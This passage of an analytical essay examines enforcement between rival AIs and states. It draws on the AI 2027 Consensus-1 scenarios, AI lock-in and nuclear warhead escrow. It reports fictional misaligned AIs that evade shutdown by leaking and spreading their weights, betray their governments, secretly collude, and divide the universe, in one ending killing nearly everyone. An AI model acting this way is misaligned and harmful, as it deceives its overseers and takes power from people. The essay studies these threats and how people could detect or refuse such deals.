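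This works for drones, which A and B can count, but not if A becomes stronger by inventing better tactics and keeping them secret.

The period before the enforcer is ready is also dangerous. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, discuss a defence system of machines that watch each other and immediately act against any that break the rules. To earn trust, its makers would publish the design and all sides would deploy it at the same time. But engineers could probably simulate such machines well before anyone could build them. Every side would then know what was coming, and the first one able to build them might attack instead of waiting for the others. Even a side that didn't want a war might strike first because it feared a rival would. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer.

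### Consensus-1, a fictional enforcer

The most detailed account of a jointly built enforcer with real power is fiction, and first appeared in AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain with each other under the guise of a peace deal between their countries, and design a joint successor called Consensus-1. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs, neither of which included human welfare. In 2030, it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

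AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives Consensus-1 a different history. Three AIs matter in this story, which reaches its crisis in late 2027:

- Agent-4, built by an American company, is misaligned. The US government orders its shutdown, but it has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it later spreads its weights across the internet.
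- Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI, is also misaligned and works secretly with Agent-4.
- Elara-3, built by another American company, is aligned and advises the US government.

More than a dozen countries start using Agent-4, and it gains control of many of their weapons. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the US keeps advancing its AI. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They contact it directly and offer a deal.

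Elara-3 can do what it wants with Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three AIs will design Consensus-1 together to enforce the deal. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which accepts the deal. Other governments learn only about a treaty to control AI, which Consensus-1 will also enforce.

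The handover takes a year:

1. At the start of 2028, governments shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. They also cut the fast links between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI on them.
2. Inspectors from several countries watch the data centres that stay open. Intelligence agencies search for hidden chips, hoping to keep them below 5% of the total, and the US looks for secret stocks of biological weapons.
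3. Factories start making chips that can run only Consensus-1. It takes nearly a year to make enough of them.
4. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. A speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

In later decades, Consensus-1 divides up space as agreed. The Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, having learned too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 had betrayed them.

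### Which steps the story argues for

The story explains the shutdown well. Elara-3 is growing stronger and might soon be able to ignore any deal based on the AIs' present strength. Agent-4 and Deep-2 might also develop a decisive weapon. Fearon and Powell described this problem. Shutting down most of the computing power slows the shift in power while factories make the enforcer's chips.

In the story, two AIs that would probably lose a war get three quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather accept less than risk everything.

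Whether this makes sense depends on how much people value space. Suppose they value Earth at 100 and all of space at 10, and would win a war with 90% probability. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 110 = 99, before subtracting the deaths, while the deal is worth more, at 100 + 2.5 = 102.5. But if they valued Earth at 1 and space at 100, fighting would be worth about 91 and the deal only 26. They would then accept the deal only if they were very strongly averse to the war itself.

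Other steps are mostly assumptions. The story doesn't explain how three rivals check that Consensus-1 has no hidden preferences. It says only that the rivals are fairly certain they built the agreement into its goals. The chips must be impossible to adapt for other AIs, and inspectors must find nearly all the hidden chips. The tools for checking what data centres are running must be ready by 2028, which the story attributes to earlier investment.

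The truce also has to last through a year in which any side could wreck it. The AI Futures Project said it was hard to tell whether this was more likely than a world war, and that the story follows the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped plan the story, found its course "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but added that similar things often happen in the group's war games.

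*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, and ran into problems with them. This is weak evidence that rivals in this position would need something like Consensus-1, and the scenario acknowledges that the problems may reflect a lack of imagination. AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

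*AI 2027 Response* doubts that the American and Chinese AIs in the original story would cooperate, because one is much stronger and they would have trouble negotiating. The 2026 version partly answers this by giving the weaker side weapons it can threaten to use. In the force model, an AI with 60 units would have little reason to share with one that has 25, unless the weaker one could do a lot of damage before it lost.

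### How long such an enforcer could last

Consensus-1 ends up with enough power that nobody can easily remove it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines how long such an institution could survive once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals, such as enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for at least millions of years.

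Human institutions change partly because people die, forget what the founders wanted or care more about their own careers. An AI institution could store its goals in many places and use error correction to keep every copy exact. If its AIs might have drifted from those goals, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the case and ask for a ruling. It could also take a majority vote among several AIs, but this helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as with Kota's AI judges.

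To stay in power, the institution would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Because it would dominate the economy, this would take only a small share of its resources. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and, eventually, running out of usable resources.

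*AGI and Lock-in* argues that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It also assumes that people or AIs will eventually learn to give an AI the goals they intend. If they don't, the paper predicts that misaligned AIs will end up ruling instead.

A lasting enforcer would spare A and B from having to prepare for the day it stops working. But it needs more force than A and B combined, which breaks the rule that nobody should have half. An enforcer with 20 units of force against their combined 80 couldn't stop them from shutting it down if it went wrong. A stronger one that could last for millions of years would preserve its mistakes for just as long. Unless A and B are very sure of their specification, they would do better to build an enforcer that they can still defeat together.

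### Nuclear warheads in escrow

Nuclear powers have considered a way to make their weapons slower to use without giving them to anyone else. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, called it strategic escrow. When the world had more than 35,000 nuclear warheads, his *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie* presented it as a faster alternative to arms control treaties.

Turner (2001), in *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, described how it would start:

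1. The United States takes 1,000 warheads off their missiles and stores them at least 300 miles away.
2. It invites Russian observers to the storage site. They may count what goes in and out, but they have no control over it.
3. Russia does the same, and the two countries repeat the process until each has only about 1,000 warheads in total outside storage.
4. The other nuclear powers join. In the end, eight countries might have about 200 warheads each, all in storage.

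The president could start this without a treaty, just as George H. W. Bush withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons without one in 1991. The United States could take its warheads back at any time, but the observers would see it happen. Turner (1998) estimated in *A New Nuclear Triad* that reassembling the weapons would take three to four days, which would give diplomats time to act.

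This arrangement is meant to make a surprise attack harder. Despite the name, it differs from the escrow A and B would use, because no outsider holds the warheads and a country that breaks the arrangement forfeits nothing. In Fearon's example of a disputed prize, a surprise attack won with probability 0.7, and no split could keep the peace. If a warning reduced the attacker's chance to 0.5, each side would need only 0.4 of the prize, so a peaceful split would be possible.

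Bailey and Barish (1998), of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, argued in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* that plans like this could make war more likely. Their main objection was that stored warheads are easy targets. If a country kept 1,000 warheads in ten depots, an attacker with 20 hidden warheads could aim two at each depot and perhaps destroy all 1,000. Destroying the 550 land-based missiles the United States had at the time would have taken hundreds of warheads. Submarines would also lose their main advantage, because they would have to come to port or meet a supply ship to collect their warheads.

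In a crisis, each side might race to put its weapons back together, without knowing whether the other would then use them. Bailey and Barish also pointed out that observers can count the warheads in a depot but can't rule out duplicates elsewhere. A government might treat the observers as enemy agents and shut them out when their warnings mattered most.

Turner believed that the prospect of even one nuclear explosion on American soil was enough to deter the United States from starting a nuclear war, and that modest numbers would deter any country. If he was right, an attacker would have to destroy nearly every warhead to be safe. This argument is convincing for the first steps, when both sides would still have many weapons ready, including some at sea. It is less convincing for the last step, when every declared warhead would be in storage and a few hidden ones could decide a war.

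He also named two political obstacles. The first was that other countries feared American missile defences would let the United States attack without risk. The second was that as long as American forces had to be ready to use nuclear weapons first, they would want more than a few hundred of them.

The United States and Russia never adopted the plan. In November 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002) noted that he proposed no new monitoring, and that Russia might feel threatened by America's ability to reverse the cuts. The United States could put warheads in storage, but no Russian observers would be there to count them.

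A later treaty, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and ran until 5 February 2026, according to Salem's *Senate panel witnesses oppose New START extension* (2026). *Lock Them Up*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), proposes moving the warheads for shorter-range weapons in Europe to a few storage sites. Inspectors could then confirm that none remained at the bases whose forces would use them.

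A and B could use the same approach for their drones. If A stored its drones' batteries 300 miles from the drones and B's observers watched the storage site, B and the enforcer would have time to join forces before an attack. A and B should spread the batteries over many sites, and the enforcer should keep its own drones ready to fly.

### People outside the deal

People own most of the computers, land and weapons that A and B have so far divided as if nobody else had a claim to them. Some of these things would belong to people in the future. In the 2026 story, humanity loses three quarters of space to two AIs that never owned any of it, in a deal that most governments don't know about.

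A deal between AIs can harm people even if it takes nothing from them directly. While A and B are rivals, people can side with one against the other, and each has a reason to expose the other's plans. An enforcer that ends their rivalry may remove both protections. Suppose A, B and the enforcer have 100 units of force between them and people have 150. People can still stop them, but if their combined force grows by 10% a month, it will pass 150 units in about 4.3 months.

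Peterson and colleagues would rather keep power spread among many AIs that serve different people and check each other. This makes it harder for one AI to take over, but it works only if the AIs don't all gain more by making a deal with each other.

### What people could see and refuse

People might notice a project like Consensus-1, because A and B would need factories, buildings and weapons. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, favours monitoring chip production, as do Scher and Thiergart. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run, and this supply chain would be hard to copy in secret.

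Data centres are also hard to hide. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from the same draft treaty, says intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. It proposes moving chips to declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off. Governments could also destroy the chips there if a country kept violating the treaty.

In the 2026 story, though, governments see the new chips and help to install them. They miss what Consensus-1 will do because the crucial clause is in its goals, which counting chips would not have revealed. To find it, they would have needed to examine the specification and the finished AI with auditors that didn't depend on Agent-4 or Deep-2, which is difficult when those AIs are much cleverer than any human auditor.

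Governments could refuse to let anyone make chips that run only one AI until their own auditors had approved that AI. They could also refuse to give the enforcer weapons, or insist on holding part of the key that controls the weapons. But refusing takes some courage if the alternative is war, and the governments in the story accept the treaty partly because they see few other options. They would also lose their leverage once robots could build chip factories without human help.

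One of the AIs might reveal the deal. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, so at least one government knows what it is agreeing to. Misaligned AIs would have less reason to confess. People could offer them a reward for reporting a secret deal, like the reward that might divide Hurwicz's guards, but they would have to make the promise credible.

### Could the enforcer protect people too?

An enforcer that can stop one AI from robbing another could also stop either of them from robbing people. In the 2026 story, Consensus-1 limits the pace of AI development and protects the quarter of space that Elara-3 holds for the United States and its allies. Without Consensus-1, people might have had to live through a war between AIs, or lose everything to the winner.

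Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. They expect human labour to lose most of its value once AI surpasses people at everything, while owners of capital get rich. An enforcer that upheld property rights could let people live on what they owned, even if they were too weak to defend it.

But A and B would need a reason to include people in the deal. One of them might care about people, as Elara-3 does. Each might also want a rule that protects the weak in case it becomes weak itself. If A expects a 10% chance of falling behind and losing 100 as a result, it should be willing to give up as much as 10 for protection. A could therefore support a rule that also covers people, but A and B could get the same protection from a rule that covers only AIs.

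While A and B still need people's factories, power stations and consent, people could make their help conditional on a share of the resources and a part in checking the enforcer. They would also need to keep enough force to affect the outcome, or a lasting say in how the enforcer uses its force. Otherwise, A and B might agree to rewrite the terms once the enforcer was running.
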